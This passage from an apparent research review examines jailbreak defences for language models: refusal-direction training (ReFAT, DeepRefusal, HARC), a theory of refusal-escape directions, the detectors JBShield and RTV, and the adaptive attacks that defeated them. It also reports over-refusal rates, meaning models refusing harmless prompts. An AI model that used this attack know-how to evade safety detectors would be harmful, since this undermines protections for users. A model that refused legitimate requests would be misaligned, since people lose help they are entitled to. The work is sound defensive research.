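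ReFAT's effect on harmless requests is less certain. In the original tests, compliance with safe XSTest prompts stayed at about 97% on Llama and fell from 92% to 88% on Mistral, but the training data included 150 other XSTest prompts. In *Does Representation Matching Make Refusal Harder to Ablate?*, Merchan, Mody and Vogelstein (2026) rebuilt the method on Llama-3.2-1B with different data. Their versions refused 21% to 24% of harmless prompts, while the original model refused 7.8%. In a separate run, they also trained the model to match the original's predictions. Refusals of harmless prompts fell from 27% to under 2%, but the model's score on a general knowledge test dropped by almost four points. Their model was much smaller than those Yu and colleagues used, and they updated all its weights instead of a small added set, so both results may be right. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large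 Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) left ReFAT out of their comparison because it had no official code and they couldn't reliably reproduce its results.

### DeepRefusal: random suppression and harmful openings

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepRefusal, which addresses a gap in ReFAT. Yu and colleagues trained models to refuse from the start of the reply, which doesn't prepare them to stop once a harmful answer has begun. DeepRefusal adds training examples that begin with the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, after which the model has to switch to a refusal.

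It also suppresses the refusal direction at random places instead of throughout most of the model. Each layer has a 50% chance of selection, and so does each token within a selected layer, so suppression reaches about a quarter of all positions, including positions in the reply. With $\tilde H$ for these partly suppressed activations, $x'$ for a harmful request and $y'_{\le k}$ for the harmful opening, the loss is

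$$\mathcal{L} = 0.2\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi(y \mid x', y'_{\le k}; \tilde H)\right] + 0.8\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi(y \mid x; \tilde H)\right]$$

The second term covers the examples without a harmful opening, both harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with answers. Training on 2,000 harmful and 4,500 harmless examples took about 45 minutes on one GPU.

| Attack | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
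|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffix | 24% → 2% | 34% → 6% | 82% → 8% | 46% → 0% |
| Prefilling | 87% → 0.4% | 30% → 0% | 96% → 0.2% | 18% → 0% |
| Obfuscation in code | 87% → 0.2% | 49% → 0% | 87% → 74% | 90% → 0% |

The two parts of the method protect against different attacks. Without the harmful openings, prefilling still succeeded 84% of the time on Llama-3, so learning to refuse without the refusal direction didn't by itself teach the model to recover in the middle of a reply. This fits Kwon's finding that prefilling works largely through ordinary continuation. Suppression mattered more for obfuscation in code. Xie and colleagues varied the chance of suppression on Llama-3 and found that code attacks succeeded 47% of the time with no suppression, 14% at a chance of 10%, and almost never at 50%. Refusals of harmless but difficult prompts rose from 20% with no suppression to 28.5%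 at a chance of 50%, and reached 49.5% when suppression was constant.

Xie and colleagues also tried recomputing the direction during training, as ReFAT does. The resulting model still gave harmful answers to 76% of requests when they suppressed its refusal signal directly, compared with 0.2% for the version with a fixed direction. Yu and colleagues reported 10% for ReFAT on the same model, and nobody has explained the difference.

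Coalson and Hong tested DeepRefusal independently on five models, rerunning the strongest attacks against each trained version. On average, six attacks succeeded 3.3% of the time against the trained models, compared with 28% against the original models. But the trained models also refused an average of 40% of 50 safe XSTest prompts, up from 8% before training. For Gemma-2-2B, refusals of these prompts rose from 2% to 66%. Some of DeepRefusal's resistance to attacks may therefore come from refusing anything that resembles a harmful request.

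Their own method extends the idea over ten rounds. Each round finds the direction the model currently relies on to refuse, then trains the model to refuse with that direction and all earlier ones suppressed. The average attack success rate fell to 1.6%, and the models refused about 20% of the safe prompts. On Llama-3-8B, removing all ten directions at once raised harmful answers only from 0% to 1%. When training suppressed only the latest direction in each round, the same test raised them to 97%. A model can evidently learn several separate ways to refuse, but it tends to return to the old ones unless training blocks them.

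### Harm signals in the reply

HARC rests on measurements during the reply as well as in the prompt. Chua and colleagues extracted the usual harmfulness and refusal directions, which Zhao and colleagues had separated, from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. They then averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of three kinds of reply and computed two more directions:

$$v_{\text{harm}}^{\text{reply}} \propto \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad v_{\text{refusal}}^{\text{reply}} \propto \bar h_{\text{refused}} - \bar h_{\text{harmful}}$$

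The refusal direction comes from comparing two kinds of reply to harmful requests, which cancels much of the difference in topic. The harmfulness direction comes from comparing harmful answers with answers to ordinary questions, so it may also reflect differences in topic.

In the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the two harmfulness directions were similar to each other, as were the two refusal directions, but the harmfulness directions were nearly perpendicular to the refusal directions. Near layer 12, all four overlapped. A jailbreak can therefore most easily affect one signal without the other in the late layers. Persona framing in the prompt suppresses the refusal signal, persuasive rewriting suppresses the harmfulness signal, and obfuscation in code suppresses both.

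Persuasive rewriting pushed the harmfulness score below that of harmless prompts in nearly every layer. Chua and colleagues suggest that the rewritten requests resemble educational or safety material. Both signals recovered during the reply under persona framing and persuasive rewriting. They stayed weaker under code obfuscation, though still distinct from those in harmless replies. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model often detects what it is producing, but too late to change the reply.

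The evidence for this has some weak points. Chua and colleagues plotted each attack at the token where its signal peaked, so the plots show its strongest reading, not a typical one. The separation between attack types was also less clear on Qwen-2.5-7B, where persona and persuasive prompts kept moderate to high scores on both directions in the prompt.

### A loss that raises both signals

HARC fine-tunes a small set of added weights, about 1% of the model's total. For a harmful prompt, let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine between the activation at the last instruction token and the harmfulness direction, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the cosine between the activation at the template token and the refusal direction. The loss penalises either cosine for falling below a margin $m$ of 0.5:

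$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\; m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\; m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

For a harmless prompt, it penalises either cosine for rising above zero:

$$L_{\text{harmless}} = \max(0,\; p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\; p_{\text{ref}})$$

Suppose a harmful prompt has a harmfulness cosine of 0.6 and a refusal cosine of 0.1, roughly the pattern of persona framing. The first term is zero because 0.6 exceeds the margin of 0.5, and the second is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Training therefore raises only the refusal cosine, and the loss falls to zero once it reaches 0.5.

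This loss raises two signals separately on the same prompts. No term in it makes refusal depend on harmfulness, so the model has to learn the connection from the signals appearing together. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that the coupling is indirect. After training, the harmfulness and refusal directions were noticeably more similar in the trained layers (25 to 28 on Llama, 21 to 24 on Qwen) and in the layers after them.

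The full objective applies the same loss to the two reply directions. It also includes ordinary training on sample refusals and a penalty for changing the model's predictions on harmless prompts. This penalty has ten times the weight of the other terms.

### What HARC achieved

Chua and colleagues report attack success on a scale from 0 to 1. A judge model scores each answer from 1 (declines) to 5 (fully complies), and they rescale the average. A result of 0.430 means the average score was 2.72, not that 43% of attempts succeeded.

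| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive rewriting, refined over several attempts | 0.470 → 0.060 | 0.748 → 0.140 |
| Persuasive rewriting, one attempt | 0.655 → 0.010 | 0.728 → 0.040 |
| Nested fiction | 0.245 → 0.010 | 0.637 → 0.010 |
| Obfuscation in code | 0.350 → 0.290 | 0.417 → 0.340 |
| Mean attack success | 0.430 → 0.092 | 0.632 → 0.133 |
| Over-refusal on XSTest | 0.109 → 0.035 | 0.091 → 0.026 |

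The fall in over-refusal is the most unusual result, since safety training normally raises it. RepBend, a rival method that alters activations more broadly, reached a mean attack success of 0.019 on Qwen, but it did so by refusing every safe XSTest prompt. CAST, which steers without training, lowered the means only to 0.355 and 0.589. Scores for knowledge, mathematics and programming hardly changed under HARC. Surprisingly, the four attacks don't include persona framing, the clearest case of harm recognised without refusal.

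Some of the improvement comes from training without the coupling. Training on refusals with the penalty for changed predictions lowered the mean over three of the attacks from 0.492 to 0.233 on Llama and from 0.631 to 0.400 on Qwen. Adding the coupling losses lowered it further, to 0.120 on Llama and 0.173 on Qwen. Coupling the directions in the prompt alone did as well on Llama (0.120) and slightly better on Qwen (0.147). The reply losses, which motivated much of the design, mainly reduced over-refusal, from 0.057 to 0.026 on Qwen.

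The advantage on harmless prompts also didn't carry over to larger models. On Llama-3.1-70B, mean attack success fell from 0.618 to 0.064, but over-refusal on XSTest rose from 0.048 to 0.065. On Qwen-2.5-72B, over-refusal rose from 0.004 to 0.035 on XSTest and from 0.027 to 0.148 on a second set of harmless requests.

### Why code obfuscation hardly improved

Chua and colleagues argue that HARC can strengthen an existing signal but can't create one. When both signals are suppressed in a prompt, the coupling has no signal to strengthen. After training, these prompts were still grouped with the harmless ones.

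That explanation is plausible, but the reason they give for it doesn't match their loss. They say that the gradient shrinks as the activation's component along a direction shrinks. For a unit direction $v$, the gradient of the cosine with respect to an activation $h$ has length

$$\lVert \nabla_h \cos(h, v) \rVert = \frac{\sqrt{1 - \cos^2(h, v)}}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

This is largest when the cosine is zero. A disguised request with both cosines at zero would have a loss of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so training on it would produce a large update. A simpler explanation is that HARC's training data consisted of plain harmful requests. What the model learns from them carries over to jailbreaks with similar activations, which code-based prompts don't have. Chua and colleagues propose including such attacks when extracting the directions, which could help under either explanation.

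Other results suggest that training can sometimes defend against these attacks. DeepRefusal nearly eliminated them on three of four models without training on any of them, but it failed on Mistral. HARC lowered the score from 0.688 to 0.242 on Llama-3.1-70B. Preference training, which doesn't use the directions, lowered it to 0.157 on Llama-3.1-8B. These models may represent the harm in disguised requests in a form or at a position that HARC's two prompt directions miss. The reply measurements suggest this, and coupling only the reply directions gave a lower score on Llama (0.220) than the full method. Xie and colleagues didn't measure harmfulness separately, so their results don't show whether DeepRefusal used an existing signal or taught the models a new one.

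### Recognition without resistance

These experiments support only part of the claim that models are inherently resistant to jailbreaks. Merchan and colleagues trained probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts in the original Llama-3.2-1B and in 12 retrained versions. The best probe in each model was about 99% accurate, although the models differed widely in how easily their refusals could be suppressed. All the models had the information needed to tell the prompts apart, and retraining changed how they used it. A modest amount of fine-tuning can turn that information into much more reliable refusal. But if a disguise removes the information, developers have to teach the model to recognise the disguise, because training has no existing signal to amplify.

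The link is also easy to undo. Fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples returned the HARC version of Llama-3.1-8B to its original behaviour, about as quickly as it undid ordinary refusal training. Chua and colleagues attribute this to the small region of activation space that HARC changes, which they also say is why it does little damage to other abilities. Undoing a method that redirects harmful activations more broadly took about 400 examples.

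This weakness matters less for a company that keeps its weights private, which is the setting HARC was designed for. But Chua and colleagues took their jailbreak prompts from previously published sets and didn't test adaptive attacks, in which an attacker adjusts prompts specifically to defeat HARC.

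## The view that a way around refusal always remains

The strong form of this view is that no useful model can close every way around refusal, but only a proof could establish that. A weaker form, which researchers can test, is that attackers who know how a defence works usually get past it. The dispute is about attacks made through prompts, because anyone with the weights can already remove the refusal direction.

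### Changing the answer without changing the meaning

Chen and colleagues argue for something close to the strong form. They treat an input as a set of embeddings because embeddings, unlike words, can change by tiny amounts. A tiny change can affect both the model's representation of how harmful the request is and its tendency to answer. In an ideally safe model, refusal of harmful requests would depend only on their harmful meaning, so a change that preserved the meaning would not affect refusal. Moving the input along a refusal-escape direction, however, shifts the model from refusing towards answering while preserving the harmful meaning as the model represents it.

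To define the direction, let $a(X)$ be a score that rises as the model moves from refusing the input $X$ to answering it. Let $g$ be the gradient of that score, which shows how the score responds to a small change in each number of the input. Let $U$ contain the directions in which a small change affects the harmful meaning, and let $P_U\,g$ be the part of $g$ that lies in $U$. The refusal-escape direction is what remains:

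$$R(X) = g - P_U\,g$$

Suppose an input has only two numbers, and only the first affects its harmful meaning. If $g = (-2, 1)$, making the request more harmful lowers the score for answering, but raising the second number by 0.5 raises the score by 0.5 without changing the meaning. Here $P_U\,g = (-2, 0)$, so $R = (0, 1)$. If $g$ were $(-2, 0)$, then $R$ would be zero, and no small change that preserves the meaning would raise the score. Chen and colleagues prove that a small meaning-preserving change can affect the score only through its overlap with $R$.

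### Where escape directions come from

Chen and colleagues trace the gradient backwards from the final activation to the input. At each step they separate the part that lies along harm-related changes from the rest. As the gradient passes back through a layer, some of the harm-related part leaks into the rest. The final activation makes a separate contribution, because part of the direction that distinguishes answering from refusing may have nothing to do with harmful meaning. Carried back to the input, these contributions add up exactly to the escape direction:

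$$R = S_{\text{norm}} + S_{\text{attention}} + S_{\text{MLP}} + S_{\text{residual}} + S_{\text{final}}$$

The first term comes from normalisation, the rescaling of activations inside each layer, and the fourth comes from adding each part's output to the residual stream. The formula is exact because it follows from the chain rule of calculus, and it holds for any size of $R$. The terms can cancel, so a model could have no escape direction at some input even if every term is nonzero.

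### Why removing them competes with helpfulness

Training can't simply remove the contributions from normalisation, residual addition and the final activation, because each vanishes only if the activations around it meet a strict geometric condition. In Chen and colleagues' account, attention and the MLPs, which hold most of a model's learned computation, therefore have to cancel these contributions. The same weights also produce the answers to harmless requests.

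Their theorem relies on a property of analytic functions, which are functions that equal a power series near every point. If two analytic functions on the same connected domain agree on even a small open region, they agree on the whole domain. For example, an analytic function that equals $x^2$ between 0 and 1 must equal $x^2$ everywhere, so it can't equal $x$ between 2 and 3.

Let $E_h$ be the adjustment that attention and the MLPs would have to make across a region of harmful inputs to cancel every escape direction, and let $E_b$ be the adjustment they need to make across a region of harmless inputs to give good answers. A model that makes exactly the adjustment $E_h$ on the harmful region must also make it on the harmless one, so if $E_h$ and $E_b$ differ, no single setting of the weights can satisfy both requirements.

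This rules out only an exact solution. No analytic function equals $x^2$ on one interval and $x$ on the other, but a polynomial can approximate both arbitrarily closely. The same reasoning would prove that no analytic model can give refusal a probability of exactly 99% across a region of harmful inputs and a lower probability elsewhere. Yet developers build models that refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that shrinking the escape directions below some threshold may be enough in practice, and that they haven't proved that $E_h$ and $E_b$ differ in every real model.

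The theorem doesn't predict how large the trade-off must be, so measurements are a better guide to its size. In Coalson and Hong's tests, for example, DeepRefusal stopped most attacks but also made models refuse many more safe prompts, though this result is for only one training method.

### What the theory assumes about prompts

The theory assumes that, at any given input, small changes affect the harmful meaning only along a limited set of directions. Chen and colleagues let this set vary from input to input, but they note that real meaning may depend on larger structures that no local set of directions captures. The theory also leaves out jailbreaks that change the model's representation of how harmful the request is. In Chua and colleagues' example, persuasive rewriting reversed the harmfulness signal. This kind of jailbreak doesn't need an escape direction, because the model no longer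 represents the request as clearly harmful.

The theorem's smoothness assumption also requires the harmful and harmless inputs to lie in one connected region where the model's computation is analytic. Some models send different tokens through different sub-networks, so the assumption holds only among inputs that take the same route. If a model routed a harmful and a harmless input differently, the theorem wouldn't apply to them.

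The largest gap in this argument is the step from small changes in embeddings to actual text. A gradient gives the slope at one point, but not how far the slope continues or whether following it would ever turn a refusal into an answer. An attacker who writes prompts must choose from a finite vocabulary and can't move an embedding by an arbitrarily small amount, so a nonzero escape direction doesn't guarantee that any sequence of words lies along it. Lin and colleagues' detector shows that small changes to embeddings can restore refusals in real models, but the defender makes those changes directly, which an attacker limited to text can't do.

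### What the experiments add

Chen and colleagues looked for escape directions in five models from the Qwen3, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-3 families. For each model and each of five attack methods, they collected 100 pairs of prompts, each consisting of a harmful request that the model refused and a jailbreak version that it answered. They then moved step by step between the two sets of embeddings and had a judge model assess the replies along the way.

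In the two Qwen3 models, many replies became harmful within the first 5% of the path. In the Llama and Gemma models, the change typically came between 20% and 60% of the way along. Qwen3's refusals therefore seem more fragile close to the original request, although the intermediate points on the path don't correspond to any text that someone could type.

Chen and colleagues also report that the escape direction accounted for nearly all of the local shift towards answering. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they had to choose a stand-in for harmful meaning. They used the single direction along which the model's tendency to answer was most sensitive at the original request. With that choice, the escape direction is zero at the original request by definition. They then added blank tokens to compare prompts of different lengths. The stand-in doesn't cover these tokens, so any sensitivity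 to them counts as an escape direction.

Three of the five attack methods keep the original request and add text around it. For these, the path changes only the added tokens, while the stand-in for meaning covers only the original ones. These sets of tokens can't overlap, so the escape direction accounts for the whole shift almost automatically. The two methods that reword the request give a better test, but a single direction still captures very little of what a request means.

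The experiments also don't include failed jailbreaks or harmless rewrites, which might show the same pattern. They don't test whether shrinking the escape directions makes jailbreaks fail, either. Chen and colleagues list both as future work. Their theory explains precisely how a model could recognise harm and still be made to answer, but it doesn't prove that every useful model can be jailbroken with some prompt.

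### JBShield and its two concepts

The weak form of the sceptical view rests on what happens to particular defences. *JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector built on the idea that a jailbreak contains two signals: a toxic concept, which marks harmful content, and a jailbreak concept, which pushes the model to comply.

To find the toxic concept, the researchers pair harmful prompts with harmless ones, subtract their activations at the last token, and take the main direction along which the differences vary. They find the jailbreak concept in the same way from jailbreaks and plain harmful prompts. Each concept has its own fixed layer, chosen because the two groups of prompts look least alike there. For a new prompt with activations $h_1$ and $h_2$ at those two layers, JBShield computes

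$$s_{\text{toxic}} = \cos\left(h_1 - \bar h_{\text{harmless}},\; v_{\text{toxic}}\right), \qquad s_{\text{jailbreak}} = \cos\left(h_2 - \bar h_{\text{harmful}},\; v_{\text{jailbreak}}\right)$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation of a group and $v$ is the direction for a concept. JBShield flags the prompt as a jailbreak only if both scores exceed their thresholds. A plain harmful request should show only the toxic concept, and the model is expected to refuse it without help.

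Zhang and colleagues also found the vocabulary words closest to each direction. The toxic direction often matched words such as "caution" and "warning". The jailbreak direction matched "sure" and "yes", or "character" and "persona" for roleplay attacks. They conclude that models detect the harm in jailbreaks but that a second signal overrides this detection. The evidence varies between attacks. For one indirect attack on Mistral-7B, the toxic direction matched only unrelated word fragments.

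With 30 prompts of each kind for calibration, JBShield's accuracy averaged 95% over nine attacks and five models. When JBShield detects the concepts, a second component steers the model by adding the toxic direction and subtracting the jailbreak direction. This reduced the average attack success rate from 61% to 2%. The detector did less well when the researchers replaced the harmful content of 850 jailbreaks with harmless content. It wrongly reported toxic content in under 10% of these prompts on the two Llama models and Vicuna-7B, but in about 81% on Mistral-7B and Vicuna-13B.

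Zhang and colleagues also tested JBShield against attacks adapted to it. None succeeded on Llama-3-8B, but success rates reached 14% on Mistral-7B and 18% on Vicuna-7B. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) then showed that the defence, which had a reported attack success rate of 0% in some settings, let through an average of 46.2% of attacks that took account of it.

That average covers five set-ups on Llama-3-8B and leaves out attempts that produced no usable prompt. Including them lowers it to about 43%. It also measures the detector alone, and with the steering component switched on the highest rate was 30.7%. These rates are still far above 0%, and both teams used the same model. The original result therefore reflects the attacks that JBShield's developers tried more than JBShield's general resistance to attack.

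### Representation Trajectory Verification

Derya and Sunar also designed a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), which compares a prompt's activations with the refusal direction in several places and combines the results into one score. A prompt therefore has to look normal in all of these places at once. In Llama-3-8B, RTV takes the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the activations at each of the last five tokens in layers 18, 25 and 32. Derya and Sunar call the resulting 15 similarities the prompt's fingerprint.

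To learn what normal fingerprints look like, they use 100 harmless and 100 plainly harmful prompts, and no jailbreaks. For each group they compute the average fingerprint $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each similarity varies and which ones tend to vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new fingerprint $f$ from a group is

$$d(f) = \sqrt{(f - \mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f - \mu)}$$

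RTV computes this distance for both groups and uses the smaller one as the score. It flags the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold, which is set so that about 5% of normal prompts would be flagged. A plainly harmful request counts as normal here, so RTV lets it through and relies on the model to refuse it.

An example with two similarities shows why this distance is more useful than an ordinary one. Suppose that harmless prompts average (0.2, 0.2) and harmful ones (0.6, 0.6). In both groups, each similarity has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the two have a correlation of 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. Then

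$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 0.010 & 0.008 \\ 0.008 & 0.010 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Prompt | Fingerprint | Distance from harmless group | Distance from harmful group | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.3, 0.3) | 1.05 | 3.16 | 1.05 |
| B | (0.3, 0.1) | 3.16 | 5.27 | 3.16 |

A and B are the same ordinary distance from the harmless average. But A's similarities are both a little high, which is common, while B has one high and one low, which is rare. With a threshold of 3, RTV would flag only B. Neither of B's similarities is unusual on its own, so a detector that checked them one at a time would miss B.

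RTV separated the attacks that had bypassed JBShield from normal prompts with an AUROC of 0.99. It caught all 164 of these attacks at the 5% setting and 133 at a stricter setting that flagged 1% of normal prompts. The normal prompts were everyday instructions from Alpaca, so these figures don't measure how often RTV would flag harmless requests that sound dangerous.

The extra layers added little. Layer 18 alone gave an AUROC of 0.992 and caught 97.6% of the attacks. Reading five tokens instead of one helped more, raising AUROC from 0.976 to 0.995 when RTV used all three layers.

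Derya and Sunar also tested RTV on the nine attacks from the JBShield study, with 50 prompts for each. It caught every prompt from five of them, but only 88% of ordinary optimised suffixes and 58% of jailbreaks that a second model had rewritten into fluent language. JBShield's accuracy on the fluent rewrites was 77%, but it used 30 examples of each attack and a separate jailbreak direction for each, so the defender must know which kind of attack to expect.

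Derya and Sunar attacked RTV with full knowledge of its layers, averages and threshold. The strongest of these attacks succeeded 7% of the time and required 13 times as much computation as the attack on JBShield.

### Do the attacker's two aims conflict?

According to Derya and Sunar, the success rate is low because the attacker's two goals conflict. The prompt has to move the activations away from refusal to get an answer, but it also has to reproduce the fingerprint of a normal prompt to escape RTV. They say that harmless prompts align positively with the refusal direction at layer 18, so suppressing refusal moves the fingerprint away from the harmless pattern. On this account, the 7% of attacks that worked involved requests whose activations were already close to those of harmless prompts.

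The signs in the argument are inconsistent. Like Arditi and colleagues, Derya and Sunar define the refusal direction as the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. Harmful prompts should therefore align with it more than harmless prompts do, but Derya and Sunar's plots show the opposite. If the sign is reversed somewhere, correcting it removes much of the conflict, because moving away from refusal normally means moving towards harmless prompts. The optimised suffix that Arditi and colleagues studied shifted harmful prompts in that direction.

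The outcomes don't clearly show a conflict either. About 95% of the informed attacks got past the model's refusal, and every prompt that escaped RTV also obtained a harmful answer. If looking normal made refusal more likely, the model should have refused some of the prompts that escaped RTV. Escaping RTV was much harder than getting past refusal, but a simpler explanation is that matching 15 related numbers at once is harder than lowering one or two scores. In that case, RTV could still be a better defence than JBShield, but attackers might overcome it with more computation.

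Derya and Sunar stopped each attempt after 600 search steps, so their step counts don't show how many more the failed attempts would have needed. The average attempt used 514.5 steps against RTV, compared with 39.6 against JBShield. Successful attempts against RTV took only 181 steps on average, which the researchers take as a sign that the remaining requests are hard for some reason other than lack of time, but they didn't test a higher limit. The formula they print for the informed attacks also doesn't match their description of it, so the attacks may have been weaker than they intended.

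All these tests used Llama-3-8B, and all the informed attacks used optimised suffixes. Derya and Sunar haven't checked whether the fingerprints separate as well in other models, where they would need to choose new layers. RTV missed 42% of the fluent rewrites, which were written without knowledge of it, so 7% is not an upper limit on what informed attackers could achieve. The researchers didn't report how many of the missed rewrites obtained harmful answers.

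Derya and Sunar also point out that other researchers have bypassed detectors that apply Mahalanobis distance to raw activations, which contain thousands of numbers. Measuring more numbers is therefore not enough to stop an informed attacker. Those attacks changed embeddings directly, which an attacker who can only enter text can't do, and nobody has yet tried them on RTV.

### What an adequate test would contain

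Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind JBShield, ran a more demanding test in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*. They gave the attacker full access to the model and the detector. Before testing, they used 200 harmless prompts to set each detector's threshold at a 5% false-positive rate. HiddenDetect, which looks for refusal words in the middle layers, caught almost none of the attacks. They calculated that 78% of attacks on Llama-2-7B and 90% on Vicuna-7B obtained a harmful answer and escaped detection.

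Zhang and colleagues' own detector measures how close a prompt is to known harmless prompts at each layer and flags unusual patterns. On Vicuna-7B, it caught 85% of the attacks designed against it. On Llama-2-7B, at a setting that caught 95% of jailbreaks, it flagged 5% of ordinary harmless prompts and 2% of harmless prompts that contain alarming words. Like JBShield's first results, these figures come from the defence's developers, and an independent team may find a stronger attack.

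Their measure of overall success also needs care. They multiply the attack success rate by the share of attacks that the detector misses:

$$\text{evasion success} = \text{attack success rate} \times (1 - \text{detection rate})$$

The formula gives the true rate only if detection is unrelated to whether the attack works. Suppose 50 of 100 attacks obtain harmful answers and the detector catches 50 of the 100. The formula gives 25%, but the true rate is zero if the detector caught the 50 that worked, and 50% if it caught the other 50.

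Drawing on the strengths and gaps of these studies, an adequate test of a defence would meet the following conditions.

- The attackers know the whole defence, including its thresholds, and at least some of them work independently of its developers.
- They adapt several types of attack to it, including fluent rewriting and persona framing as well as optimised suffixes.
- They first confirm that each attack works on the undefended model, then increase the budget until the success rate stops rising.
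- The defender fixes the threshold in advance on separate harmless prompts, and the test includes harmless requests that sound dangerous or use the same wrappers as jailbreaks.
- The main result is the share of all attempts in which the same prompt escapes the defence and obtains an answer that is harmful in practice, with people checking a sample of the judge's decisions.
- The test covers several models of different families and sizes.

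Most published evaluations fall well short of this. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* tested its defence on 100 jailbreaks and 100 harmless prompts. Its datasets contained mainly personas and explicit instructions to ignore safety rules, with no optimised suffixes. The tests of HARC also used only published jailbreaks. Such tests can show how a defence handles known prompts, but not how hard it would be for an attacker to find new ones.

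## Whether the signals track harm or wording

A defence that reads a model's activations needs a signal that tracks harm rather than the wording common to harmful prompts in public test sets. A detector that relied on wording would flag harmless questions that sound alarming, and attackers could evade it by phrasing harmful requests in unfamiliar ways.

### Probes that fail on unfamiliar prompts

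In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested probes on seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained a classifier on the last layer's activation at the last token, using one set of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts. Accuracy was above 98% on new prompts from the same sets.

They then kept the probes fixed and tested them on three sets of prompts not used in training. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, and the harmful ones came from one of two sets of risky questions. The table shows, for some of the probes, the share of prompts each classified correctly.

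| Model | Harmful training set | Familiar sets | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 85.6% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 89.8% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

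HarmBench contains only harmful prompts, so a score of 29.0% means the probe missed 71% of them. A badly placed threshold can't fully explain this, because the probe also wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless Dolly prompts at the same threshold. Any threshold with fewer false alarms on Dolly would have caught at most 29% of HarmBench. The Gemma probe flagged about 10% of the Dolly prompts and none of the HarmBench prompts.

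To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues first trained naive Bayes classifiers, which count words and short word sequences and have no access to a language model. These reached 84% to 100% accuracy on familiar data, and most scored above 95%. Word counts were therefore enough to solve most of the task on which the probes had done well.

Next, they asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of prompts with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Across three models and four test sets, the probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these cleaned prompts as harmful. When GPT-4o reworded the cleaned prompts to remove their typical phrasing, the Llama-3.1-8B probe correctly classified 96% to 98% of them as harmless, up from about 21%.

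The rewording result shows that phrasing had a large effect on the probes, but not that they relied on phrasing alone, because Wang and colleagues didn't reword harmful prompts in the same way. If the probes had classified those as safe too, that would have shown they were responding almost entirely to phrasing. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which suggests that alarming vocabulary affected them as well.

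### A missing signal or a poor training set?

These failures are better explained by the probes learning the format of their training sets than by the models lacking a general harm signal. In training, nearly all prompts phrased like the test-set attacks were harmful, and nearly all everyday instructions were harmless. A probe could therefore classify almost every training prompt correctly by format alone, so training did little to make it learn anything else.

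Results from the first layer support the view that the probes track wording rather than harm. Probes there reached 94% to 98% accuracy in three models on data similar to their training data, although the models had done very little processing by that point. Using a middle layer or a more flexible classifier didn't solve the problem, because probes could still fit the same training data by relying on wording.

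Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe. The models labelled 96.5% to 99.8% of the AdvBench and HarmBench prompts as harmful and at least 99.8% of the Alpaca and Dolly prompts as harmless. They could evidently tell the sets apart without examples of either. But word counts can also separate these sets, and the researchers didn't ask the models about the cleaned prompts or XSTest. Asking about safety may also lead a model to make a judgement that it wouldn't make while answering a request.

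The researchers plotted the activations along the directions of greatest variation. Harmful prompts and their cleaned versions fell close together, while prompts from unfamiliar sets formed separate clusters. This shows that activations can differ more between datasets than between harmful and harmless prompts, though there could still be a harm signal along a less prominent direction.

### Separating alarming words from harm

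Kwon, who had found that models still register harm under prefilling, tested whether the probe in that study was responding to alarming words. Kwon had trained the probe on AdvBench and Alpaca, much as Wang and colleagues had trained theirs. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, it separated safe from unsafe XSTest prompts with an AUROC of 0.79 and flagged only 12% of the safe ones. However, it gave the unsafe XSTest prompts an average score of just 0.49, compared with about 0.97 for AdvBench prompts, so it was much less sensitive to harm phrased in other ways.

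In a second check, Kwon sorted existing prompts into four groups of 120 by whether they were harmful and whether they contained alarming words. Kwon fixed the list of alarming words before looking at any results.

| Prompts | Source | Share refused | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with alarming words | AdvBench | 100% | 0.983 |
| Harmful, without them | AdvBench | 100% | 0.982 |
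| Harmless, with alarming words | XSTest | 59% | 0.225 |
| Harmless, without them | Alpaca | 8% | 0.035 |

In a regression on these results, harm raised the log-odds of refusal by 5.12 and alarming words raised them by 2.20. Qwen refused every harmful prompt, so comparing the first two rows couldn't show whether alarming words made it more likely to refuse harmful prompts. Kwon therefore repeated the test on SmolLM2, which refuses less often, and harm again had the larger effect. SmolLM2 refused 66% of harmful prompts with alarming words, 59% of harmful prompts without them, and 12% of harmless prompts with them.

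This design controls well for vocabulary but not for format. Both groups of harmful prompts came from AdvBench and shared its phrasing, whether or not they contained alarming words, while both groups of harmless prompts came from elsewhere. A classifier that recognised AdvBench's style could also produce nearly equal scores in the first two rows, and Wang and colleagues found that their probes relied on that style.

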